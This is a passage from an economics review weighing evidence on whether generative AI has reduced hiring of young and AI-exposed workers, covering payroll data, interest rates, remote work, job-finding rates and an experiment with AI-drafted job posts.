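If coder employment had grown at the same rate as other employment in each industry, it would have grown by z = Σ sᵢgᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of coders who work in industry i and gᵢ is employment growth among everyone else in that industry. For example, if 60% of coders work at software firms, where other employment grows by 1%, and 40% work at banks, where it grows by 2%, z is 1.4%. Any difference between z and the actual growth in coder employment must come from something specific to coders. After this adjustment, coder employment was still growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

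Crane and Soto studied coders of all ages, so their result doesn't show whether the slowdown was concentrated among beginners. It does make a slump in the technology industry a less likely explanation. But firms in many industries might have hired too many programmers in 2021 and then hired fewer, and the adjustment would also treat that decline as specific to coders.

The Texas records that Dodini and Smith cite suggest an effect on recent graduates in the same direction as the ADP result. They also suggest that AI has led some current students to change what they study. The article gives no figures for either effect, so it is not evidence for the size of the ADP result.

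### Interest rates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a regression to test several rival explanations for the ADP gap:

gₒ = a + Σ b_q 1[o is in fifth q] + controls + eₒ

gₒ is the growth in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupation o from November 2022 to June 2026. The least exposed fifth of occupations is the baseline, so b₅ is the difference in growth between the most and least exposed fifths. A control changes b₅ if it explains growth and is related to exposure. The main estimates use only firms with records since 2018 so that the economists can examine earlier trends.

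| Controls | Gap (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Interest-rate exposure | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| College share | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

With all three controls, the gap is no longer statistically significant. The data are compatible both with no gap and with one as large as the original estimate.

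Controlling for interest-rate exposure barely changes the gap, but the control has a serious weakness. It measures how employment in each occupation responded to interest-rate surprises before 2020, when the largest responses were in work such as construction. It may therefore miss some effects on software and finance of the rise in rates that began in March 2022.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for interest rates. It uses monthly records of unemployment insurance claims to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupations was claiming benefits. That chance is usually much lower in exposed occupations than in others. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, and stabilised after the release.

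Frank and colleagues found that the advantage shrank as the Federal Reserve's interest rate rose. A model without interest rates estimates a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release, but the effect almost disappears when the model allows rates to affect exposed occupations differently from other occupations.

Their result is a good reason not to treat ChatGPT's release as the start of a clean experiment. It is less informative about young workers, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. A fall in hiring could keep them out of work without adding to claims. There was also only one run of interest rate increases in this period, so anything else that worsened during 2022 and 2023 would fit the model almost as well.

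Frank and colleagues also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, which do cover new graduates. They found that the classes of 2021 and later were less likely than earlier classes to start in exposed jobs, and that these differences appeared before ChatGPT was released. Some of this could reflect restaurants and shops rehiring after the pandemic, because the study compared exposed jobs with jobs in general. The timing is still evidence against dating the whole decline to ChatGPT.

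The employment gap between young and experienced workers in the ADP records kept growing after interest rates stabilised and then fell, so rates are a poor explanation for its later growth. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the fall in young workers' relative employment by mid-2025. Rates therefore probably contributed, mostly early in the decline.

### Education

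Adding an occupation's share of college graduates to the regression halves the gap. The interpretation depends on whether education is a confounder or part of the way AI affects employment.

Something unrelated to AI could have hurt young graduates' job prospects. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, so a regression that doesn't control for education would wrongly attribute that harm to AI. The pandemic, for example, disrupted recent graduates' studies, so employers might find them less well prepared. Government cuts are another possible cause. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points out that federal hiring freezes and delayed research grants would matter more to most new PhDs than layoffs at a technology company.

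AI could instead affect young workers through their education. Universities teach written knowledge, such as accounting rules and programming languages, and language models learn from written text. Experienced workers also know things that are hard to learn from a book, such as how to handle an angry client. If AI replaces mainly textbook knowledge, the occupations that hire the most graduates will lose the most junior jobs. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect that the economists want to measure.

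The regression gives the same numbers in either case. It also has few occupations that could help separate the effect of education from that of exposure, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without education as the ends of a range, from about 9 to 18 points.

They also grouped occupations by their share of graduates. Where fewer than 30% of workers had degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed occupations and rose in the least exposed, so education can't be the whole explanation. Where more than 70% had degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference. The second result is what one would expect if something had hurt young graduates in general.

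### Remote work

A beginner who sits next to an experienced colleague can easily ask questions and get help with mistakes early. Remote work makes both harder, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many studies have blamed AI for job losses that remote work caused.

In their model, a firm values a junior partly for the work they do now and partly because they may become a senior. In simplified notation, the value of a junior to the firm is

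J = (a − w + gS)/(r + g + d)

Here a is what the junior adds each month minus the cost of supervision, and w is the wage. S is the value of a senior, g is the monthly chance of becoming one, r is the interest rate and d is the chance of leaving.

Suppose a senior is worth $20,000 to the firm, juniors take three years on average to become seniors, and a − w is $100 a month. With r at 0.4% and d at 2%, a junior is worth about $12,660. If remote work lengthens the average training time to four years and adds $100 a month in supervision costs, that value falls to about $9,290. The firm then has a reason to recruit fewer juniors relative to seniors, even if it has never used AI.

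The same occupations tend to be exposed to both AI and remote work. Across 683 occupations, Lambert and Schindler found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two kinds of exposure. They studied 243 million hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and estimated the percentage-point change in the junior share of hires after 2022 for each standard deviation of exposure.

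| Data compared | Exposure | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Occupations within states | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Occupations within firms | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Occupations within firms | AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each look harmful when modeled separately. When the model includes both, the remote work effect remains and most of the AI effect disappears. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had offered remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later moved away from junior workers more than similar firms that had not.

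Other research supports the remote-work explanation. Higher Ed Dive describes a New York Fed analysis in which unemployment in jobs that can be done remotely rose by one percentage point among young workers and fell slightly among older workers. Joshua Mask (2026), an economist at Temple University, found that people who entered remote-exposed occupations after 2020 earned about 2% less. That timing fits the shift to remote work better than the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

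The ADP records give nearly the opposite result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, the AI effect grew once the model included exposure to both AI and remote work. By 2025, each standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a 1.5 percentage point fall in the junior share of hires relative to 2019, while each standard deviation of remote work exposure was associated with a 0.6 point rise. The replication is also imperfect evidence for an AI effect, because the estimate for 2018, before either shock, was almost as far from the 2019 baseline as the estimate for 2022.

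The studies may disagree partly because the ADP study defines juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler use seniority levels that Revelio Labs infers from job titles and career histories. A 35-year-old who changes career and starts in an entry-level job is junior only by the second definition. The ADP study also uses payroll records, while the Revelio data come from online profiles, which cover some workers much better than others.

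Bank tellers and receptionists help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because AI can do much of their work but they can't easily do it from home. In the ADP data, employment of young workers also grew more slowly in exposed occupations like these. Remote work therefore can't explain the whole gap, though it may explain some of the decline in office jobs.

Both sides use imperfect measures. The management professor Peter Cappelli has seen junior staff suffer when senior colleagues stay at home, but Lambert and Schindler's paper did not persuade him because it measures remote work and AI so indirectly (Fortune, 2026). Lambert and Schindler say that their results don't rule out strong effects of AI and apply only to the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms with more remote work were also quicker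 to adopt generative AI. If so, controlling for remote work could also remove some of AI's effect.

### Over-hiring in 2021 and early 2022

Firms may have hired too many people after the pandemic. Berger (2026), in *More hiring. More layoffs. Why you should be doing more of both*, describes US hiring as "red-hot" in 2021, before a large decline that began early in 2022. A firm that recruited two years' worth of analysts in one year could stop recruiting for the next year even if AI had no effect. *Did the Canaries Just Die*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, criticises an earlier version of the ADP study for starting in 2022, because the study could then capture this correction in the technology sector.

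In the longer ADP series, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall only undid the earlier rise, and by November 2022 the gap was roughly back at its pre-pandemic level. If firms had only been correcting that temporary boom, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

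The technology sector does not account for the result either. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the estimated gap, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. This is also evidence against another possible explanation, a 2022 change in US tax law that stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software.

A stronger version of the over-hiring argument is that many recruits from 2021 stayed and now fill posts that new graduates would otherwise get. Someone hired at 23 in 2021 was about 28 in 2026, and so no longer counted as a young worker. If the argument is right, employment of 26-to-30-year-olds in exposed occupations should have grown unusually fast. It grew about 5 points more slowly than in the least exposed occupations, although the difference isn't statistically significant. The recruits of 2021 may have held back hiring for a while,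 but there is no sign of an increase in this age group large enough to explain the whole employment gap for young workers.

### Slow hiring and new entrants

William Rodgers and Alice Kassens point out in the St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) that a slowdown in hiring, whatever its cause, hurts people without jobs first. Someone with a job can keep it when firms stop recruiting, but a new graduate needs a vacancy. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of 18-to-24-year-olds with jobs fell by 2.2 percentage points, while the share among people aged 25 to 64 hardly changed.

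Firms can also become choosier in a downturn. In a model by Forsythe (2022), they hire all applicants in a boom because each vacancy attracts few people, but hire only experienced applicants in a downturn, when more people apply. Beginners can therefore lose far more than their share of openings even if technology hasn't changed.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees. The institute takes this as a sign that AI is probably not driving the increase, since young people without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

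In *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens tried to separate the effects of the general slowdown from those of AI. The share of recent college graduates with jobs fell by 3.2 percentage points. Their model links a fall of 2.6 points to fewer job openings and one of 0.8 points to growing demand for AI skills.

These estimates are fragile. The same model implies that shrinking manufacturing employment raised the share of graduates with jobs by 2.2 points, which is hard to believe. Its five factors together predict a fall of only 1.1 points, about a third of the actual fall. The AI measure counts job postings that list AI skills, so it can't show whether firms used AI to replace beginners.

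A general slowdown could explain why young workers did worse than older ones. It less easily explains why employment of young workers fell in exposed occupations and grew in others, but it could account for some of that difference because people enter different occupations at different ages.

Suppose accounting and cooking each employ 1,000 people aged 22 to 25. Every year 250 of them turn 26, and nobody else leaves. Accountants usually start after university, so firms must hire all 250 replacements. Among cooks, 150 of the replacements already work as cooks when they turn 22, so firms hire only 100. If employers cut hiring by 10% in both occupations, the number of young accountants falls by 25 in the first year, and the number of young cooks falls by 10.

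Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the age at which people start work could explain the gap. They looked at jobs that don't require a degree, where people start at more similar ages, and at workers aged 18 to 21. Employment in more and less exposed occupations diverged in much the same way in both groups, though the figures for the youngest workers are noisier. Starting age therefore can't account for most of the gap.

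## Job-finding rates and labour market tightness by AI exposure

Economists use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to study how long people spend looking for work. Payroll records can't show this because they cover only people with jobs. The survey's interviewers ask people whether they have a job, whether they are looking for one, and what work they do or last did. They return to the same households in consecutive months, so researchers can calculate job-finding and separation rates for workers in different occupations.

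Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, combined this survey with vacancy data up to May 2026. Their study applies matching theory to AI more directly than any other so far, because it compares the number of vacancies with the number of job seekers in exposed and unexposed occupations.

### Dividing vacancies and job seekers by occupation

JOLTS reports vacancies by industry but not by occupation. Ahn and Carollo therefore divide each industry's vacancies among occupations in proportion to its Lightcast postings:

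Vₒ = Σᵢ (Lₒᵢ/Lᵢ) × Vᵢ

Vᵢ is the number of JOLTS vacancies in industry i, Lᵢ is the number of online postings in that industry, and Lₒᵢ is the number of those postings that are for occupation o. Only the mix of occupations in each industry's postings matters, so the result is affected by errors in that mix but not by a general rise in online advertising.

Suppose banks have 100 vacancies and advertise all of them online. Restaurants have 200 vacancies. They advertise every accounting job but at first only 30 of their 190 jobs for cooks. Two years later, restaurants have the same vacancies but advertise 70 of the jobs for cooks.

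| Job | True vacancies | Postings at first | Estimated vacancies | Postings later | Estimated vacancies later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accountants | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bank guards | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Restaurant accountants | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| Restaurant cooks | 190 | 30 | 150 | 70 | 175 |
| All accountants | 90 | 90 | 130 | 90 | 105 |

The estimate for accountants starts 44% too high and then falls by 19%, although no employer wants fewer accountants. If more low-exposure jobs moved online after 2022, this method would wrongly show falling demand for exposed workers.

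Ahn and Carollo divide job seekers among occupations according to where unemployed people found work over the previous 12 months. If a third of those who found work became accountants, they count a third of all unemployed people as looking for accounting jobs. As a result, measured tightness can rise when firms cut hiring and jobs in an occupation become harder to get. With 300 people unemployed and 90 accounting vacancies, tightness for accountants is 90/100, or 0.9. If the share of job finders who become accountants drops to a quarter and vacancies stay at 90, only 75 people are counted as looking for accounting jobs, and tightness rises to 1.2.

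This bias would hide a fall in tightness among exposed workers, not create one. It also seems small, because Ahn and Carollo got essentially the same tightness when they used people's last occupations instead.

### What happened to exposed workers

The table shows how unemployment changed between late 2022 and May 2026 in Ahn and Carollo's four exposure groups. The last column gives each group's increase multiplied by its share of the labour force.

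| Share of tasks exposed | Typical jobs | Share of labour force | Rise in unemployment (points) | Added to national rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Cashiers, cleaners, cooks | 34% | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 25–50% | Truck drivers, teachers, nurses | 43% | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 50–75% | Secretaries, accountants, receptionists | 19% | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 75% or more | Software developers, bookkeepers, data entry staff | 4% | 1.4 | 0.06 |

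Unemployment rose by far the most in the most exposed group, but the group is so small that it added less than a tenth of the national rise of 0.7 points. Another 0.2 points came from people whose occupation can't be determined from the survey, nearly all of them new to the labour force. Exposed workers also started from a strong position, as unemployment since 2012 has averaged 3.7% in the most exposed group and 7.6% in the least exposed.

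Ahn and Carollo attribute most of the rise in unemployment among exposed workers to slower job-finding. Separations also edged up more in the most exposed group than elsewhere, though this was less noticeable than the slowdown in job-finding. Because so few of these workers lose their jobs, even a tiny change in separations matters. At the group's average rates since 2012, 0.8% of those with jobs become unemployed each month and 24.4% of the unemployed find work, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.2% in the flow equation. If the separation rate rose to 0.9%, unemployment would rise by about 0.4 points, more than a quarter of the actual increase. If separations didn't change, the job-finding rate would have to fall to about 17% to produce the whole increase.

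The survey can't measure these changes precisely in a group this small. Ahn and Carollo's regression on job-finding since 2023 includes about 1,070 unemployed people a month. If 4% of them come from the most exposed occupations, that group's job-finding rate is based on roughly 40 people a month. Averaging over 12 months helps, but a few people can still change the result.

The pattern is similar in a larger group, the roughly 24% of the labour force who have above-average AI exposure and work in an industry with above-average AI adoption. The unemployment rate in this group rose by almost one percentage point, compared with about 0.5 points among workers with high exposure but low adoption, such as hospital nurses, and 0.4 points among workers with low exposure and low adoption. The job-finding rate fell steadily in the high-exposure, high-adoption group and much less in the others.

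Tightness, the number of vacancies per job seeker, changed in a similar way. It is still higher for high-exposure workers than for other workers, but since 2023 it has stayed below its pre-pandemic level. For low-exposure workers, it has largely returned to its pre-pandemic level. Ahn and Carollo found this both with the β score and with a measure of exposure based on how people use Claude.

Wages also suggest that employers wanted fewer exposed workers. Before language models, hourly pay grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster for each additional standard deviation of exposure. A shortage of applicants should have widened that gap, but it has since shrunk by about half.

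In the first half of 2026, job-finding rates and labour market tightness improved for workers with high AI exposure and high AI adoption. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) also found that the long-term unemployment rate had been stable since August 2025, though graduates made up a growing share of people out of work for six months or more.

### Whether AI has raised the natural rate

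If weak demand is keeping exposed workers unemployed, lower interest rates could help them by encouraging firms to expand. Lower rates would help much less if those workers' skills no longer matched the available jobs. According to Reuters' *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise* (2026), Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook warned in February that AI could raise unemployment in a way that lower rates might not be able to counter. Economists would call this a rise in the natural rate of unemployment.

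Ahn and Carollo estimate the change in the natural rate in two ways. One extends a 1987 model by Richard Jackman and Stephen Roper, who defined structural unemployment as the number of job seekers who would have to change sector for tightness to be equal everywhere:

SU = ½ Σ |Uᵢ − (U/V)Vᵢ|

In the earlier example, 72 people were looking for office work, which had 28 vacancies, and 28 were looking for care work, which had 72. By this definition, 44 of the 100 job seekers would have to move from office work to care work.

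Ahn and Carollo compared people's chances of finding a job rather than labour market tightness. They first used data from 2023 onwards to predict whether an unemployed person would find work within a month. Each additional standard deviation of AI exposure lowered the chance by 1.1 percentage points. Each additional standard deviation of AI adoption lowered it by about 2.1 points, though the effect weakened at high levels of adoption.

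They then used the same equation to predict the chances of every unemployed person in the survey since 2012. The more these predictions vary, the more unequal people's prospects are. A matching function in which hires depend on vacancies raised to the power α converts this variation into structural unemployment:

SU ≈ U × SD(f)/(α × f × √(2π))

SD(f) is the standard deviation of people's chances of finding a job. Ahn and Carollo calculate that AI exposure and adoption added 0.8 percentage points to it after November 2022. With unemployment at 4%, job-finding at 30% and α at 0.3, structural unemployment rises by

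4 × 0.008/(0.3 × 0.3 × 2.51) = 0.14 points

With α at 0.5, it rises by 0.09 points.

This estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equation holds the effect of AI exposure and adoption constant from 2012 to 2026 and so can't show that the effect changed when language models arrived. Predicted chances of finding a job grow further apart when the adoption scores do, and those scores rose sharply in 2024 and 2025 as more employers advertised for AI skills. On average since 2012, 22.9% of unemployed workers with high exposure and high adoption found a job each month, against 28.5% of those with low exposure and low adoption, and most of that period came before ChatGPT. If much of the difference predates ChatGPT, rising adoption scores would widen the gap in predicted chances even if actual chances hadn't changed. Running the same regression on earlier years would help show how much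 of the difference is new.

Another problem with the conversion to structural unemployment is that it assumes people find work slowly because their field has few vacancies per job seeker. Exposed workers find work slowly even though they have more vacancies per job seeker than others. Ahn and Carollo attribute this to lower matching efficiency.

Suppose there are equal numbers of exposed and other job seekers, with two vacancies per exposed job seeker and one per other job seeker. If tightness for the exposed group falls to 1.6 vacancies per job seeker, the share of all job seekers who would have to switch groups to equalise tightness drops from 17% to 12%. Weaker demand for exposed workers could therefore make them worse off while reducing mismatch as Jackman and Roper defined it.

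Ahn and Carollo's other method avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on differences in tightness. For each of the four combinations of exposure and adoption, they split the monthly job-finding and separation rates into a slow trend, a business-cycle component and random noise. They leave out March 2020 to December 2021 because of the pandemic. They then put the trends into the flow equation to get a natural rate for each group.

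The average of the four rates, weighted by each group's share of the labour force, rose by about 0.2 points between December 2022 and May 2026. The two economists measured each group's contribution to the rise by holding each in turn at its 2022 rate. Workers with high exposure and high adoption contributed 0.12 points, those with high exposure and low adoption 0.05, and those with low exposure and low adoption another 0.05.

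This group makes up 24% of the labour force, so its contribution of 0.12 points means that its own natural rate rose by about half a point. In the model, about half of the rise in the group's unemployment is therefore lasting.

That judgement depends heavily on how the model defines a cycle. Ahn and Carollo assume that cycles last three years and fade quickly, so the model tends to treat longer weakness as a change in the trend. By May 2026, hiring had been weak for more than three years. A long slump in the technology industry could therefore look like a rise in the natural rate, and the estimate would probably fall if job-finding kept recovering. Ahn and Carollo stress the uncertainty and describe their results as a risk that the natural rate is higher. Their two estimates are similar, but this adds little support because both use the same survey and neither separates AI from other things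 that affect the same workers.

### Strongly attached workers and graduates

In the Richmond Fed article *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) grouped people by their work histories. About 55% of the population are "primary" workers, who are almost always employed. Another 14% are "secondary" workers, who often move in and out of unemployment. The rest are mostly outside the labour force.

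Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for primary workers and 2 points for secondary workers. In the Great Recession, it fell by 19 points for primary workers and 10 for secondary workers. Recessions usually hurt the job prospects of both groups, so the recent difference suggests that something besides a general slowdown was affecting people with steady careers. Borovičková and Macaluso also ranked occupations by Webb's patent-based score and found that the rate at which people left unemployment had fallen most in highly exposed occupations.

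Their follow-up, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, calculates how much each group contributed to the national decline. The national rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the unemployed:

f = Σ w_g f_g

If the job-finding rate falls by 13 points for a group that makes up 10% of the unemployed, the average rate falls by 1.3 points. A fall of only 4 points for a group that makes up half of the unemployed lowers the average more, by 2 points. Primary workers are rarely unemployed, so even a steep fall in their job-finding rate has a limited effect on the average.

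Between July 2023 and March 2026, primary and secondary workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the national decline, while those in highly exposed occupations accounted for at most a third. Changes in the groups' shares explained less than 3% of the decline.

AI's contribution is probably smaller than a third, because part of the decline among exposed workers would have happened anyway. If the job-finding rate fell by 10 points for exposed workers and by 4 points for everybody else, only 6 points would be specific to exposed occupations, and the share would fall from a third to a fifth. AI could account for more if it also made finding work harder for less exposed people, for example because former office workers were applying for the same jobs.

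The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) divides job seekers by age and education. The job-finding rate of the unemployed fell from 30% in January 2023 to 25% in January 2026. The rate fell by 30% among college graduates and by 18% among people with some college education, but rose among those who hadn't finished high school. The decline was particularly large among people aged 35 to 54. In the three years from December 2006, which included the Great Recession, the rate fell at every level of education.

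AI could help to explain the decline among graduates, many of whom do desk work. But it is a poor explanation for the pattern among people who weren't looking for work, where the share who started a job each month fell by 23% for those with only a high school diploma and didn't fall at all for graduates. Employers usually draw in less educated people from outside the labour force when hiring is strong, so the fall among the less educated looks more like a return to normal after the post-pandemic boom.

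In *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken*, written for the Dallas Fed, Cheremukhin and Rincker describe a recovering market for primary workers and a worsening one for secondary workers. This seems to be the opposite of what the Richmond economists Borovičková and Macaluso concluded, largely because the two studies look at different groups of primary workers. Cheremukhin and Rincker's evidence of recovery comes from people who move directly from one job to another, whereas Borovičková and Macaluso measured how quickly unemployed primary workers find jobs. An employed software developer may get a better offer even while laid-off developers struggle to find work.

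The two banks' analyses also differ on layoffs. In the Richmond Fed interview *The Rise in Long-Term Unemployment* (2026), Borovičková attributed the whole rise in unemployment to people leaving it more slowly. Cheremukhin and Rincker calculate that unemployment rose by 0.83 percentage points between December 2023 and November 2025, with lower hiring contributing 0.49 points and more firing 0.40. (The contributions overlap slightly.) Their period leaves out the first year after job-finding peaked, when hiring was already slowing, which may explain part of the difference.

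When an experienced worker changes jobs, their old employer normally has a post to fill, and the chain of replacements should eventually create an opening for someone who is unemployed. Cheremukhin and Rincker found that more job-switching was followed by lower unemployment in the 2010s, but that this link has since weakened or broken. They suggest that unemployed people may lack the skills that AI has made valuable, that firms may be shrinking by not replacing leavers, or that cautious employers may prefer applicants who already have jobs. The link also broke in the late 1990s, so such a break isn't specific to language models.

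### From exposed workers to an effect of AI

Several teams have found that workers exposed to AI are taking longer to find jobs. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, and that slower job-finding explains this better than faster separations. These studies rely on the same household survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent data.

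The choice of exposure groups and dates can even reverse the result. EIG (2025), a study by the think tank Economic Innovation Group, found that between 2022 and early 2025 unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group is much narrower. Combining their two most exposed groups, which make up 23% of the labour force, reduces the rise from 1.4 points to about 0.7. When they assign an exposure score to everyone whose occupation is unknown, the rise in the least exposed group becomes 0.9 points instead of 0.4. With both changes, exposed workers no longer look clearly worse off than the least exposed. The EIG figures also stop more than a year earlier, before the latest increases.

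Even where the gap is real, a slump in the technology industry could have caused it. Borovičková and Macaluso found that a similar gap between exposed and less exposed primary workers opened briefly in the early 2000s. They link it to the spread of personal computers, but many internet companies also collapsed then, putting programmers and engineers out of work. Comparing workers with high and low adoption doesn't rule out a slump either, because the high-adoption group includes software firms and banks while the low-adoption group includes hospitals and construction companies.

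Ahn and Carollo try to control for weak demand by including each occupation's tightness, the number of vacancies per job seeker, in their job-finding regression. In theory, people should find work faster when tightness is higher. In the regression, tightness has almost no relation to job-finding, so the occupation figures are probably too noisy to control for a slump. Even with a more accurate measure, controlling for tightness would remove part of AI's effect if AI led firms to withdraw vacancies.

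The check on remote work is also unconvincing. Exposure and adoption are still associated with slower job-finding when the regression includes telework, but the same regression implies that teleworking raises the chance of finding a job within a month by 73 percentage points. Survey respondents answer the telework question only when they are working, so this variable probably identifies people who have already found jobs.

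The evidence is better on interest rates, which Iscenko and Curto Millet blamed for the 2022 fall in postings for exposed occupations. *You're (not) Hired* found that hiring, separations and employment in highly exposed industries had not been unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. This makes interest rates less likely to be the main cause, although the rate increases of 2022 and 2023 were exceptionally steep.

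The recovery in 2026 is hard to explain if firms were steadily replacing exposed workers. AI systems improved over that period and more firms used them, so job-finding rates should have kept falling. Ahn and Carollo suggest that firms may have held back on hiring while they were unsure what AI would be able to do, and that this uncertainty is now fading. That fits the theory that expected automation can reduce hiring before it happens. But without a separate measure of firms' uncertainty about AI, this explanation could account for either a fall or a rise in hiring. A general improvement in the economy could also have helped exposed workers.

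### Why new entrants look different in different data

The payroll records showed a 19% shortfall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Borovičková and Macaluso found that the job-finding rate fell only modestly among new entrants, and by less than among people who had lost or left a job. They concluded that the main change was not among entrants.

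The two results cover different groups. Borovičková and Macaluso's entrants are unemployed people looking for a first job or returning after at least five years away, while the payroll study covers everyone aged 22 to 25. A graduate who quit a restaurant job to look for accounting work is a young worker but not a new entrant. A student who starts a job straight after graduating may never be unemployed, so unemployment data miss both students hired this way and jobs of this kind that firms no longer offer.

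The San Francisco Fed economists note that about two-thirds of people who move into work each month come from outside the labour force. In the Dallas Fed article *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco found that unemployed young people in the most exposed group found jobs at much the same rate as other groups. But among young people just entering the labour force, the rate at which they went straight into the most exposed third of occupations fell by more than three percentage points after November 2023. The entry rate held steady only for jobs with low exposure.

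The overall job-finding rate can barely change even when hiring into exposed jobs falls sharply. Suppose 100 new entrants are looking for work, and each month 15 find exposed jobs and 15 find other jobs. If those numbers change to 12 and 17, hiring into exposed jobs falls by a fifth, but the overall job-finding rate falls only from 30% to 29%. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured the rate at which young people start jobs in exposed occupations and found a relative fall of 14%. This is closer to the payroll result, though it is barely statistically significant.

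Different exposure scores can't explain the conflict, because Borovičková and Macaluso report one job-finding rate for all new entrants. Somebody who has never worked has no previous occupation to score. Ahn and Carollo have the same problem with about 55% of new entrants. When they include these people, they give them the average score of people with similar education and demographics who worked in only one month of the survey. This places many of them in the low-exposure group. If AI keeps a computer science graduate from getting a first programming job, the graduate may therefore add to measured unemployment in the low-exposure group.

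Different definitions and samples explain most of the disagreement, but not all of it. Kaymak found slower job-finding among young people in exposed occupations, while Atkinson and Yamco found no difference among the unemployed. Atkinson and Yamco's data end in September 2025, and both studies divide a small sample by age and occupation, so later changes or chance could explain the remaining disagreement.

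Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching made their unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this wider measure had not risen significantly over earlier summers either. It should have risen if many graduates had given up looking while still wanting to work. Those who missed out on AI-exposed jobs more likely took other work or stayed in education. Unemployment figures can't show whether they now earn less or do work that doesn't use their degree.

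## Experiments on AI in job advertising, applications and screening

Firms also use AI to advertise jobs and choose among applicants, and job seekers use it to apply. These uses can change the number of hires per vacancy even if no employer has automated any work. Because AI can write an advertisement in seconds, employers may advertise jobs they aren't sure they want to fill. Applicants can tailor letters just as quickly, and those letters may reveal little about them. Either change could make matching efficiency appear to fall, which could be mistaken for a sign that displaced workers lack the skills for the remaining jobs. Researchers have run experiments on several of these uses, but they can rarely do so for displacement.

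### More job posts but no more hires

Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, report an experiment on a website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming. Their earlier draft, *More, but Worse* (2024), describes the design. Between 7 June and 20 July 2023, 181,962 newly registered employers began writing their first job post, and the site offered a randomly chosen group of them a first draft written by a language model. About three-quarters of this group accepted, described the job in a sentence or two, and received a post they could edit.

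Employers offered a draft were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing it, but they made no more hires. The 2024 draft gives the underlying rates:

| Per 1,000 employers | No AI draft | Offered an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Posted a job | 248 | 304 |
| Hired someone within 14 days | 48 | 48 |
| Hires per job posted | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The sample is large enough to rule out a rise in hiring of more than about 4%. In MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, Wiles explains that the tool attracted employers who only wanted to see who was available. Consistent with this, employers who were offered a draft contacted fewer applicants per post. The AI posts were also vaguer, so some employers who did want to hire may have received less suitable applicants and given up.

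The experiment can't fully separate these two explanations. The vaguer wording may have done no harm if none of the 56 extra posts led to a hire, but if some of them did, other posts must have led to fewer hires than before.

The extra posts hurt job seekers, who sent 106,565 more applications to the group with AI drafts. Wiles and Horton estimate that job seekers' losses per post were six times the value of the time employers saved. Before AI, a long post suggested that the employer was serious. AI drafts were all about the same length, so applicants could no longer judge seriousness by length.

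The main result stayed the same between versions, though the estimates changed slightly. The 2024 draft reported 20% more posts, 40% less writing time and an 18% lower chance that a post led to a hire. The later version reported a 15% lower chance. If posts rise by 19% and hires stay the same, hires per post fall by about 16%.

Employers' behaviour may have changed more than the estimates. The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo in mid-2023, when few employers had experience with such tools.

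### What a cover letter tells an employer

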